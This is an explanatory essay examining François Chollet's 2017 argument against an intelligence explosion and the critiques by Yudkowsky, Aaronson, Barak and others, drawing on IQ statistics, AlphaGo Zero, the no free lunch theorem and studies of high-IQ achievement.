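# Does the range of human intelligence limit machine intelligence? François Chollet's 2017 argument and its critics

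## Chollet's 2017 argument from people with high IQs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each AI designs a better one. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an explosion would follow.

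The loop in Good's argument is an example of recursive self-improvement, a process whose output makes the process more capable. Other examples are robots that build better robots and money that earns more money to invest. Such a process can be fast or slow, and it can speed up or gradually stop.

An IQ score ranks a person's test results against those of a reference population. Test publishers set the mean at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores 130 or more. Someone who scores 140 did better than nearly everyone in the reference group, but is not "twice as intelligent" as someone who scores 70, because the score gives a rank and not an amount.

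In November 2017, François Chollet was 28 and worked at Google as a software engineer and AI researcher. He was best known for Keras, a code library for building neural networks that he released in 2015. Keras had over two million users when he left Google, according to *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!* (Jia and Amatriain, 2024). He published his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" on 27 November 2017. His own site now lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", a claim that is much easier to defend.

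Chollet was arguing against the "seed AI" story, in which someone builds a first AI slightly better than people at solving problems in general. That AI starts designing better AIs, and the loop would "immediately leave human intelligence in the dust". The quotation comes from a passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. Yudkowsky had coined "seed AI" in 1998, and he accepted Chollet's description as more or less what he had meant.

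### From clever people to clever machines

Chollet gave several arguments. The one about people with high IQs runs like this:

1. If the brain decided how well anyone solves problems, people with IQs far outside the normal range would lead lives far outside it too. They would solve problems that everyone had thought unsolvable, and they would "take over the world", as some people fear a smarter-than-human AI will do.
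2. They do neither. Exceptionally high-IQ people do not gain a matching degree of control over their surroundings, and they do not clear up the major outstanding problems.
3. So the limit lies in the environment: the tools, knowledge, schooling and opportunities that a person has to work with.
4. An AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, would meet the same limit. It would probably become no more capable than a smart living person.

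Chollet compared tuning an agent's brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not by itself raise the output of the whole line. He argued that mind, body and surroundings would have to improve together.

Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quotes Chollet's figures in a long extract. Chollet granted that IQ matters over most of the scale, and that a person with an IQ of 130 is much more likely than one with an IQ of 70 to do well at "the problem of life". He cited Lewis Terman's study of high-IQ Californian schoolchildren, begun in the 1920s, and a 2006 meta-study by Strenze, which he took to show a visible but weak correlation between IQ and socioeconomic success. But he wrote that the correlation breaks down past a certain point, and that nothing suggests someone at 170 is more likely than someone at 130 to have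 a greater impact in their field. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, one of 124, and Chollet noted that plenty of mediocre scientists score the same. He asked how many of the "roughly 50,000" living people with IQs of 170 or more would ever solve a problem a tenth as significant as Watson's.

Chollet's argument about the environment relied more on thought experiments. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with one language of fewer than 5,000 words, no writing and few cognitive challenges, and could not have become a modern scientist, however good their brain was. Chollet thought the present was only somewhat better. He wrote that today's environment, like past ones, does not let highly intelligent people use their full potential, in a passage that Crivello quotes and disputes in *Heroes on the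 Shoulders of Giants*. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) rejected the claim in the essay's title but agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains why a person changed history, and he pointed to the "rather sad story" of William James Sidis.

The argument bundles together three claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

The first claim, which concerns only people, is that returns to intelligence flatten out within the range of human ability. Returns to intelligence here means how much more a mind achieves as its problem-solving ability rises. Chollet puts the flattening at an IQ of around 130. Studies that follow high scorers through their careers can test this, but the claim also has a conceptual problem. Chollet wrote that exceptional intelligence does not bring "proportionally exceptional" power, but IQ scores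 are ranks, so they can't be used to tell whether power rises in proportion to intelligence. A forty-point gap at the top of the scale may reflect a large difference in ability or a rather small one.

Even if achievement does level off at high IQs, Chollet's argument depends on the environment being the cause, and there are other possible causes. Tests are less accurate at the top, which obscures any real differences between the people there. Drive and persistence also vary among people, and they are not features of the environment. A commenter in a thread on the web forum LessWrong, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, noted that motivation either does not matter to a computer or, once somebody builds it in, would count as part of the machine's intelligence. If high-IQ people mostly fall short because they lack drive, their record is little evidence about a machine whose designers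 can supply it.

The last claim is that the limit on people also applies to machines. Yudkowsky objected most strongly to this claim, arguing that all human brains are similar in size, speed and design. Chollet's example somewhat supports Yudkowsky's objection, because it puts the AI in a human body and so removes any advantage it might have from running faster, being larger or connecting directly to other computers.

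The argument also has a gap between its steps. Steps 1 and 2 are evidence against the view that the brain determines everything, but hardly anyone needs that view to expect an intelligence explosion. It would be enough for a much better brain to achieve much more in our current environment, and someone can believe this while agreeing that Feynman would have got nowhere in the Stone Age.

### How many people have an IQ of 170?

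Chollet did not explain how he arrived at 50,000. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 170 is about 4.67 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, 1 person in 652,598 scores that high or higher, according to the rarity table in *visualising brightness* (Thompson, 2019). The United Nations (2017) put the world's population at 7.6 billion in the year of the essay, so about 12,000 people would reach that score, roughly a quarter of Chollet's number.

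Some older tests, including the 1960 and 1986 editions of the Stanford–Binet, used a standard deviation of 16. On that scale, the same score is only 4.375 standard deviations above the mean, and the count rises to about 46,000. Chollet's figure was probably a rounded version of this one.

| Assumed world mean | Standard deviation | Share at 170 or above | People among 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
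| 100 | 15 | 1 in 653,000 | about 12,000 |
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 165,000 | about 46,000 |
| 95 | 15 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 2,200 |
| 105 | 15 | 1 in 136,000 | about 56,000 |

The last two rows are included because nobody has established that the world's mean IQ is 100. Publishers set the mean at 100 for the population on which they norm a test, usually the people of one rich country. Another LessWrong commenter raised this point against the essay's defenders. According to *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience*, the publishers of the WAIS-IV, a leading adult test, normed it for American use on 2,200 people, and most countries have few cognitive tests with norms good enough for clinical work. Assuming a mean of 95 gives an answer of about 2,200, and assuming a mean of 105 gives about 56,000.

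A sample of 2,200 would probably include nobody with an IQ of 170, and most tests stop at 160. The figure of 50,000 therefore comes from extrapolating a bell curve into a range with almost no measurements. The true number is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands.

The factor of four barely weakens the argument, because Chollet's question about Watson has the same force with 12,000 people as with 50,000. The larger problem is base rates, which a LessWrong commenter mentioned in passing. About 8.7% of a population with standard norms scores between 120 and 140, which is some 665 million people worldwide. Even if Chollet's 50,000 is right, there are over 13,000 people in that range for every person at 170 or above. If each person in the higher group were a thousand times as likely to make a discovery on Watson's scale, more than nine in ten of the two groups' discoveries would still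 come from the lower group.

The ratio is presumably smaller among working scientists, since people who score well on tests more often become scientists. But we should expect to see examples like Feynman and Watson whether returns to IQ flatten at 130 or keep climbing steeply. To distinguish these possibilities, we need the rate of achievement per person at each IQ level, which a list of famous scientists and their scores doesn't provide.

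### The essay's other arguments

Chollet also argued that human intelligence is mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions, and that one scientist's thinking may matter to the whole process about as much as one transistor matters to a chip. On this view, it is civilization that improves itself, as it has for thousands of years, and AI will be one more tool it uses. He added that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than itself.

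He also held that the loop yields only linear progress. He wrote that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, although far more people and money went into it, because bottlenecks build up as fast as resources do. Barak and Crivello both disagreed with this claim.

Chollet's most technical argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which he took to prove that general intelligence does not exist. David Wolpert and William Macready developed theorems of this kind in the 1990s. Suppose a program sees the first 20 of 21 coin flips and has to guess the last. Each possible run of 20 flips begins two sequences, one ending in heads and one in tails, so any way of guessing is right half the time on average across all sequences. Likewise, no method of prediction beats chance on average across all possible problems of this sort. Chollet concluded that intelligence only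 makes sense relative to a specific problem, and that human intelligence is specialized in the problem of being human.

The theorem averages over all possible problems, but the world contains only some of them. Nearly all possible sequences are patternless noise. At most one string of binary digits in 512 can be produced by a program ten or more binary digits shorter than the string itself. Real data, however, have patterns. The sun has risen every day so far, and a mind that expects it to rise tomorrow will do well here, though it would gain nothing from such expectations in a universe of pure noise.

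In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky used coin flips to show that generality comes in degrees. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with that bias and useless for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Within a couple of hundred flips, it does about as well on the 73% coin as the specialized rule, and it can also adapt to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still and can notice that heads-tails-tails keeps repeating, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. None of these methods beats chance across all possible sequences, but in a world with patterns, some do better than others over a far wider range of problems.

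This answer is incomplete. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, wrote that he never meant to claim that all problems are equally likely, and that pointing out that they are not doesn't settle which method to use. A method's success depends on how well its built-in biases match the problems it meets, so the answer has to show such a match. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, looked for one. They took neural networks designed for photographs and trained them on tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged as images. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. The language model GPT-3 favored simple number sequences over complex ones, and so did language models that had not yet been trained. Real data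 also tend to be simple, so the bias of these systems matches them well outside the tasks for which people built the systems.

Chollet is right that any mind, human or artificial, works only because it suits the kind of world it is in. But the no free lunch theorem applies to a chimpanzee's brain as much as to an engineer's, and it doesn't limit intelligence to the level of either.

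## The replies of December 2017

Yudkowsky published his MIRI reply on 6 December 2017, nine days after the essay. Chollet had complained on Twitter that he was getting only "braindead arguments and insults", and Yudkowsky thought Chollet deserved better. He set out to check whether Chollet's arguments rule out an intelligence explosion, not to prove that one will happen.

### Near-identical brains

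Chollet drew conclusions about machines from the cleverest people, and Yudkowsky replied that the cleverest people hardly differ from anyone else. He argued that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster, and that Einstein could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack.

The last point rests on genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genetic parts, each useless without the others, and half the population carries each part. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so a child inherits each part more or less independently, and the chance of getting all ten is one half to the tenth power, or about 1 in 1,024. Natural selection can hardly favor the parts, because nearly everyone who carries one gets no benefit from it. Complex machinery therefore has to evolve gradually, with each new part spreading through a species that already has the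 earlier ones. Everyone ends up with the same machinery, except where a part is broken. Yudkowsky compared people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments.

This calculation doesn't cover small genetic differences that simply add up, which can make one person cleverer than another. But genetic shuffling keeps people bunched together on these differences too. If 1,000 gene variants each helped a little, and everyone had an even chance of carrying each one, the average person would have 500 of them and the luckiest of 7.6 billion people would have about 600, far short of 1,000.

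Yudkowsky had argued for years that people misjudge differences in intelligence. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarizes his view that people treat the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee as about equal to the gap between an average person and Einstein, even though the second gap is tiny compared with the first when measured by neurons or evolutionary work.

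The best answer predates the debate. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace pointed out that the smartest people need not have better-designed brains, and may just have better copies of the same design. Suppose a yard is full of nearly identical rocket cars, some of which barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. You could make a slow one fast with an afternoon of tinkering, but you wouldn't learn how hard it is to design a rocket car. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, then we likewise can't infer how hard it is to design a better mind from the similarity between a dull brain and a brilliant one.

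Grace was disputing a different claim, that AI would cross the human range almost instantly. The record in board games supports her, though it doesn't show how far above people a machine can go. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, chess programs took roughly forty years to improve from a rating of 1300, that of a weak club player, to the world champion's 2800. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human scale.

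The similarity of human brains weakens Chollet's inference, because people are a tiny and very uniform sample of possible minds. But it doesn't show that minds outside the sample would achieve much more. We can't tell from such a sample whether a better brain would help or whether the environment is the limit.

### Chimpanzees and culture

Yudkowsky thinks anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence has to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out human intelligence. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, so by Chollet's reasoning, an observer who knew only chimpanzees could have concluded that no animal would ever walk on the Moon.

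Chollet's essay does offer culture as an explanation. He wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that children who grow up outside human society never develop human intelligence. On this account, humans reached the Moon because of civilization, and a human brain without it is not so impressive.

Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have not built a civilization like ours. Something about human brains lets people learn language and add to what earlier generations knew, so culture can't account for the whole gap by itself. An AI would not have to start without that knowledge, because it could read what people have already written. The question is then how much more a better mind could do with the same material. Yudkowsky also disputed what Chollet concluded from feral children. Evolution tends to rely on whatever is always present, and human children always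 had other humans around. The fact that a human brain needs company to develop properly therefore doesn't prove that most of its intelligence comes from outside.

Yudkowsky (2013) had himself set out a stronger version of the cultural argument four years earlier, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In this version, our ancestors may have crossed a threshold that nobody can cross twice. A thousand people who pass on 1% of what they work out can eventually overtake a hundred million who pass on nothing, because only the thousand accumulate knowledge. But going from 1% to 100% multiplies the total by only a hundred, so a thousand perfect communicators would lose to a hundred million people at 1%. If the gap between chimpanzees and humans came mostly from a step like the first one, we shouldn't expect a better brain to repeat it.

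Yudkowsky answered that humans, as a young species, have probably not crossed every threshold. The printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing. People also can't copy themselves, expand onto more hardware or rewrite their own code, and each of these could be a threshold. He admitted that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain.

The chimpanzee comparison refutes the general rule that the best members of one species mark the limit for all minds. It is much weaker as evidence of another jump of the same size, since we have seen only one.

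### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's other counterexample was a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described the program in October 2017, seven weeks before his reply.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. For each position, a neural network rated the possible moves and estimated who would win. A search then used those ratings to explore continuations, which usually produced better moves than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the final results, and the improved network made the next searches stronger.

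After 36 hours the program outperformed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind held a formal match between the two after 72 hours. It also trained a larger network for longer and matched it against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

| Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
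| about 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero played using four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48, so the improvement did not come from more hardware during play. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training.

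Yudkowsky wrote that no human could have reinvented Go alone and then beaten the greatest masters. So in Go, at least, the range of human ability is no guide to what a machine can do. He challenged anyone who thinks it is a guide for intelligence in general to explain how intelligence in general differs from Go.

Silver and colleagues acknowledged that they gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate the result of any sequence of moves and to score finished games. They said the method was most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. The program also played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day over 1,300 years. Nobody can run 4.9 million practice rounds of a drug trial or a company launch, or trust a simulation of one as completely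 as a simulation of a Go board.

Go had no environmental bottleneck because a computer could simulate the whole environment. How far the example applies to other fields depends on how easily a machine can practice in them and check its results. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems" such as protein folding.

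Chollet later partly conceded this point. In *François Chollet*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman brought up AlphaGo and asked whether ability could grow explosively within one kind of task. Chollet replied that for "a specific vertical", meaning a single field, "it's probably possible to some extent". He still thought that bottlenecks would prevent a general explosion. But designing AI is itself a field, and in Good's argument, explosive gains in that field are enough to start a general explosion.

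Yudkowsky also used chess to answer Chollet's claim that only civilization as a whole could create superhuman AI. Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated on an online forum under four strong players. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently. The game is a rather unfavorable test of cooperation, though, because a crowd choosing one move at a time can't divide the work as scientists do when one group builds an instrument and another uses it.

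### How much von Neumann's record can show

Yudkowsky tested Chollet's argument on John von Neumann, the mathematician often called the smartest person who ever lived. He could easily imagine a world where von Neumann was exactly as impressive as he was in ours, and where a mind 100 times larger and a million times faster would get an enormous amount done. He therefore didn't consider von Neumann's life strong evidence against such a world.

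Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The revised odds that a hypothesis is true equal the original odds multiplied by how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance that returns to intelligence continue far beyond the human level starts with odds of 1 to 1.

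- If the human record is 0.9 times as likely in that world as in the other, the odds become 0.9 to 1, and belief falls to 0.9/1.9, or 47%.
- If the record is only 0.3 times as likely, belief falls to 0.3/1.3, or 23%.

Neither man gave a number, but their dispute is over this ratio. Someone who thinks achievement follows one smooth curve, from dull people through geniuses to machines, should pick a low one, because a flat stretch at the top of the human range then suggests that greater intelligence would achieve little more. Someone who thinks a machine's advantages would lie in speed, size and copying should pick a ratio close to 1, since people barely differ in those respects and their lives would look much the same either way. Yudkowsky's case seems strong for speed and copying but weaker for quality of thought, where people do differ and a plateau would be some evidence about machines.

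All of this assumes that Chollet's plateau is real. If achievement keeps rising with IQ, the ratio could be above 1, and the human record would be evidence for returns to intelligence beyond the human range. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the 50% probability to 60%.

### Faster researchers

Chollet wrote that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky called this startling and proposed a thought experiment in which the minds of AI researchers run 1,000 times faster in a virtual world, where they have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI progress would speed up about 50 times, with the remaining factor of 20 lost to waiting for computers.

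A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much that guess assumes. Yudkowsky didn't use it, so this is only an illustration. If thinking takes up a share *p* of research time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else stays the same, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *s* at 1,000, a speed-up of 50 requires *p* to be about 98%. The result is very sensitive to that share:

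| Share of research time spent thinking | Speed-up when thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 48 times |
| 99% | 91 times |

At 50%, even infinitely fast thought would only double the pace, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

Yudkowsky also guessed that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up AI research by a factor of 5 at most. By the same formula, a fivefold gain would mean that computing takes 80% of the time, and research can't be both 98% thinking and 80% computing. His "at most" leaves some room, but the likelier explanation is that the shares of thinking and computing are not fixed. Yudkowsky expected the fast researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. The 98% would then describe their work after they had adapted, rather than an ordinary working day in 2017.

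In his 2013 paper Yudkowsky suggested a rough way to tell what limits a field. If a laboratory closes at night so that its staff can sleep, human brains are probably holding the field back. Particle physicists and astronomers schedule every minute on their instruments, so thinking faster would mostly leave them waiting for instrument time. Mathematicians are limited almost entirely by their own thinking. AI research falls somewhere between, since researchers go home while their computers keep training models. That makes 98% look high, unless the researchers could find experiments that needed much less computing.

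Still, Chollet's sentence is false even at 50%, because a factor that could double the pace of a field is a significant bottleneck. But a doubling is far short of an explosion, and much of the disagreement depends on a share of research time that neither man had measured.

### Aaronson, LessWrong and Barak

In *Quickies*, a blog post from early December 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said Chollet's essay had "profoundly annoyed" him. Chollet had claimed that people of extreme intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and Aaronson replied, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" These examples show that some brilliant people do achieve extraordinary things, but not how often, because Aaronson picked them for their success.

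Aaronson's better objection was to the word "impossibility". Computer scientists have a standard for proving that something is impossible, and Aaronson thought Chollet had come nowhere near meeting it, although he found some of Chollet's criticisms valuable. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who argued the opposite side.

On LessWrong, the person who posted the link in the thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* disagreed with Chollet's conclusion but defended parts of the essay, including the point that most people with exceptionally high IQs never solve a major problem. The commenter who dismissed motivation as a limit on computers also dismissed social class. That is right, since a program isn't born into a social class, but machines have other handicaps, because they need people to pay for their computing time and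 give them access to laboratories. The same commenter thought the difference between humans and animals was a better scale for AI than the differences among humans, and accepted only Chollet's section on bottlenecks, an argument the economist Robin Hanson had made years before.

Another commenter joked that, by Chollet's logic, a faster processor could not speed up a computer unless its keyboard and mouse were upgraded too. The objection holds only for a computer that spends its time calculating, and Chollet thought the world was more like one that spends its time waiting for a typist.

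Boaz Barak, who shared Chollet's doubts about what intelligence alone can do for a person, took a position between the two sides. He expected that an algorithm would soon have an IQ of 300, "or whatever the maximum possible value is", but he didn't think the score would matter much. He argued instead that average humans have made a good deal of progress in 200,000 years, and that simulating a larger population of them at higher speed would speed up discovery. This argument doesn't assume any returns to intelligence above the human level, so the disappointing careers of people with high IQs don't count against it.

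Barak expected acceleration to come from people using their tools to build better tools, which is close to Chollet's picture of a civilization that improves itself. Unlike Chollet, he thought science was already speeding up. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent science had advanced at a steady pace, but he blamed human bureaucracies for this and did not expect a single machine to have that problem.

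## What studies of high-IQ people show

Much of the debate in December 2017 was about what would follow if achievement stopped rising above an IQ of about 130. Psychologists and economists have followed tens of thousands of people from youth into adulthood, and their studies provide evidence on whether achievement stops rising there.

### The scores of Feynman, Watson and Shockley

Like Chollet, the psychologist Anders Ericsson cited great scientists with modest IQ scores. He gave the same figures for Feynman and Watson, and added 125 for William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the transistor.

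Feynman's IQ score of 125 comes from a school test. Russell Warne, a psychologist who works for an IQ-test company, traced the score to a 1992 biography by James Gleick. Nobody has found the original record or even the name of the test. Warne thinks Feynman took it at about 15. The pseudonymous writer gwern argues for an earlier date, around 1930 or before, because Gleick mentions the score close to a story in which Feynman is still asking about simple algebra. A school test of that period probably gave a ratio IQ (a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100), which modern tests no longer use.

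Such a test probably had too few hard questions to separate a bright pupil from an exceptional one. It may also have emphasized verbal skill, and someone with brilliant mathematical ability and ordinary verbal ability can average out at 125. In 1939 Feynman came first in the Putnam competition, the hardest mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, by a margin that astounded the scorers.

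IQ scores also change between childhood and adulthood. If childhood and adult scores correlate at 0.7, children who score 125 would average 117.5 as adults, with a standard deviation of about 10.7. Roughly one in eight would score above 130 as adults, and one in 200 above 145. If ability helps in science at all, a list of great scientists with modest school scores will include many whose scores had risen by adulthood.

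Sources usually give Watson's IQ of 124 without naming the test or the date. Shockley's history is better known, because Terman's team screened him and another future Nobel laureate, Luis Alvarez, and rejected both for scoring too low. Their reported scores vary, though, and one account puts both men in the mid-130s. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman*, simulated the selection from 168,000 candidates, allowing for test error and the link between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. They found that Terman was unlikely to pick a future laureate, mainly because laureates are rare and his cut-off was high.

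### Why most great scientists don't have extreme IQs

The base-rate problem also arises just above Chollet's plateau. People with IQs between 130 and 145 outnumber those above 145 by about 16 to 1. If each person in the higher group were five times as likely to become a great scientist, about 76% of the great scientists from the two groups would still come from the lower one.

In the LessWrong thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, the person who posted the link asked how many of the "millions" of people with IQs above 150 had won a Nobel Prize or something similar. In 2017 there were about 3.3 million such people on standard norms, and there were a few hundred living winners of science Nobels. Even if all those winners had IQs above 150, only about one person in 10,000 in that range would have a prize. The greatest achievements are so few that nearly all people with very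 high IQs will miss out on them, however steeply the returns to IQ rise.

### Achievement above 130

The best evidence on this range comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed gifted children for decades. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) explain in *Intellectual Precocity* that a fair test of a plateau needs an exam hard enough to separate people within the top 1%, a large sample, rare achievements to count, and enough years for people to achieve them. The project therefore gave children the SAT, a college entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds, by age 13.

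The researchers split more than 2,300 children from the top 1%, which starts at an IQ of about 135, into four groups by score. Over 25 years later, the top group were much more likely than the bottom group to have a doctorate, a research publication, a patent or an income in the top 5%. Similar gaps remained when the researchers accounted for education level and university quality. Chollet wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence that people with an IQ of 170 have more impact than people with an IQ of 130, but Lubinski and Benbow cite similar results from as early as 2005.

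Two other groups had scores in mathematics or verbal reasoning that only one child in 10,000 reaches. Nearly all their members had estimated IQs of 160 or more.

| Achievement | Precocious Youth study (320 people) | Duke University study (259 people) | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% | under 2% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% | about 1% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% | under 1% in science and technology |

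These people also achieved more than typical members of the top 1%, so achievement keeps rising with IQ well past 130. But three-quarters of the first group had published nothing in a peer-reviewed journal. By the age of 38, the group had produced 392 papers in science and technology, according to Vanderbilt University (2014), an average of little more than one each. A patent is also a much smaller achievement than discovering the structure of DNA, and discoveries on that scale are too rare for a study of a few hundred people to measure.

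Some of the gap may come from opportunity. Lubinski and Benbow report that enough special teaching raises gifted children's chances of an exceptional career, and the highest scorers may well receive more of it. This is consistent with Chollet's view that surroundings matter, but not with a plateau at an IQ of 130.

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested whether the benefits of higher ability level off in the general population. They used four studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, the earliest from 1957. People who scored higher in youth tended to have better outcomes in most areas of work, education, health and social life, and the relationship was usually linear. Allowing for a curve explained an average of only 0.1% more of the variation in outcomes, and the researchers found no point beyond which higher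 scores stopped helping.

This is good evidence against a plateau at 100 or 120, but weaker evidence against one at 130, because so few people score that high. If ability explained 25% of the variation in some outcome, close to the strongest link in the study, and the benefit stopped at 130, a curve would explain only a little over 0.1% more of the variation than a straight line. A sample of this size would include only about 66 people above 145. The Precocious Youth study is smaller but has far more people in the relevant range.

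### Income

Chollet's premise looks stronger when researchers measure success by pay. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' view that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability".

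But Keuschnigg and colleagues grouped men by pay and compared their ability, while Chollet's claim is about how much people achieve at each level of ability. If each extra IQ point raised a man's chance of earning at least €60,000, and luck alone decided which of these well-paid men earned €200,000, then men earning €200,000 would be no abler on average than men earning €60,000. Yet average pay would still rise with IQ, even at the highest IQs.

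The Swedish scores also can't distinguish an IQ of 130 from one of 170, because the military sorts men into nine bands and the top band starts at about 126. The University of Amsterdam (2023) added that the findings may not extend to women, other countries or other kinds of ability.

The Swedish findings do not seem to extend even to Finland. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with records on several hundred thousand Finnish conscripts. The two countries' curves are very similar until the top tenth of earners, where average ability levels off in Sweden but climbs more steeply in Finland. Terviö also sorted the men by ability, as a test of Chollet's claim requires, and found that average earnings rose across the whole range, more steeply near the top. His paper is a preliminary draft, and he could not explain the difference between the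 countries. The Finnish statistics office replaces the highest wages with a single figure, but this would tend to hide a rise at the top, not create one. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, a study of adult finances, likewise found that savings curved upward with ability, although the curve was no longer significant after adjusting for income.

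Power is harder to measure than pay, but an earlier Swedish study led by Renée Adams looked at who runs large companies. According to the NZ Herald, it found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability. Half of these executives therefore came from that 17%, so someone in that group was about five times as likely to run a large company as someone outside it.

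Studies of income and scientific output can reach different results because people with similar ability choose different careers, and because discoverers collect only part of what their discoveries are worth. A gifted mathematician may prefer a university post to a much better-paid job at a bank. Top pay also depends on family connections, timing and the size of the employer. Patents are closer to what Chollet meant by solving problems. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with under 1% of those below the median. The evidence on solving problems is therefore mostly against a plateau, while the evidence on money and power is mixed.

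### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky could accept any of these results and still say that people occupy one small dot among possible minds. Scott Alexander questioned that picture on Slate Star Codex in August 2017, almost four months before Chollet's essay. He had found it convincing until he saw the evidence of slow progress in chess and Go that Grace collected for the research project AI Impacts. AI Impacts (2020) later estimated how long machines took to cross the human range in several tasks.

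| Task | Range of human performance | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than the best | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner to better than the best | over 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner to better than the best | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Image classification | untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The chess record also extends above the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs improved from a rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, when they passed the best human, and reached 3558 by 2020. They gained about 43 points a year within the human range and 47 a year above it. Ratings for computers and people are only roughly comparable, but the programs' improvement didn't slow when they passed the world champion.

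Years of progress are a poor measure of ability, though, because they depend on how hard people work on a problem and which methods they use. A commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that early chess programs searched every possible sequence of moves. Each extra move they looked ahead multiplied the number of positions, so even exponentially faster computers improved these programs only at a steady rate. The short time for images is also uncertain, because AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the untrained level on five people and the trained level on one expert.

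The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people and language models on one scale of performance on technical tests. On that scale, models passed the average person in late 2022 and experts in particular fields in 2025. The best human performers are as far above the experts as the experts are above average people, which suggests a wide human range. But most of the human groups had only two to four scores each. When the researchers included tests of common sense, average people scored higher than the experts, so the scale works only for some kinds of task.

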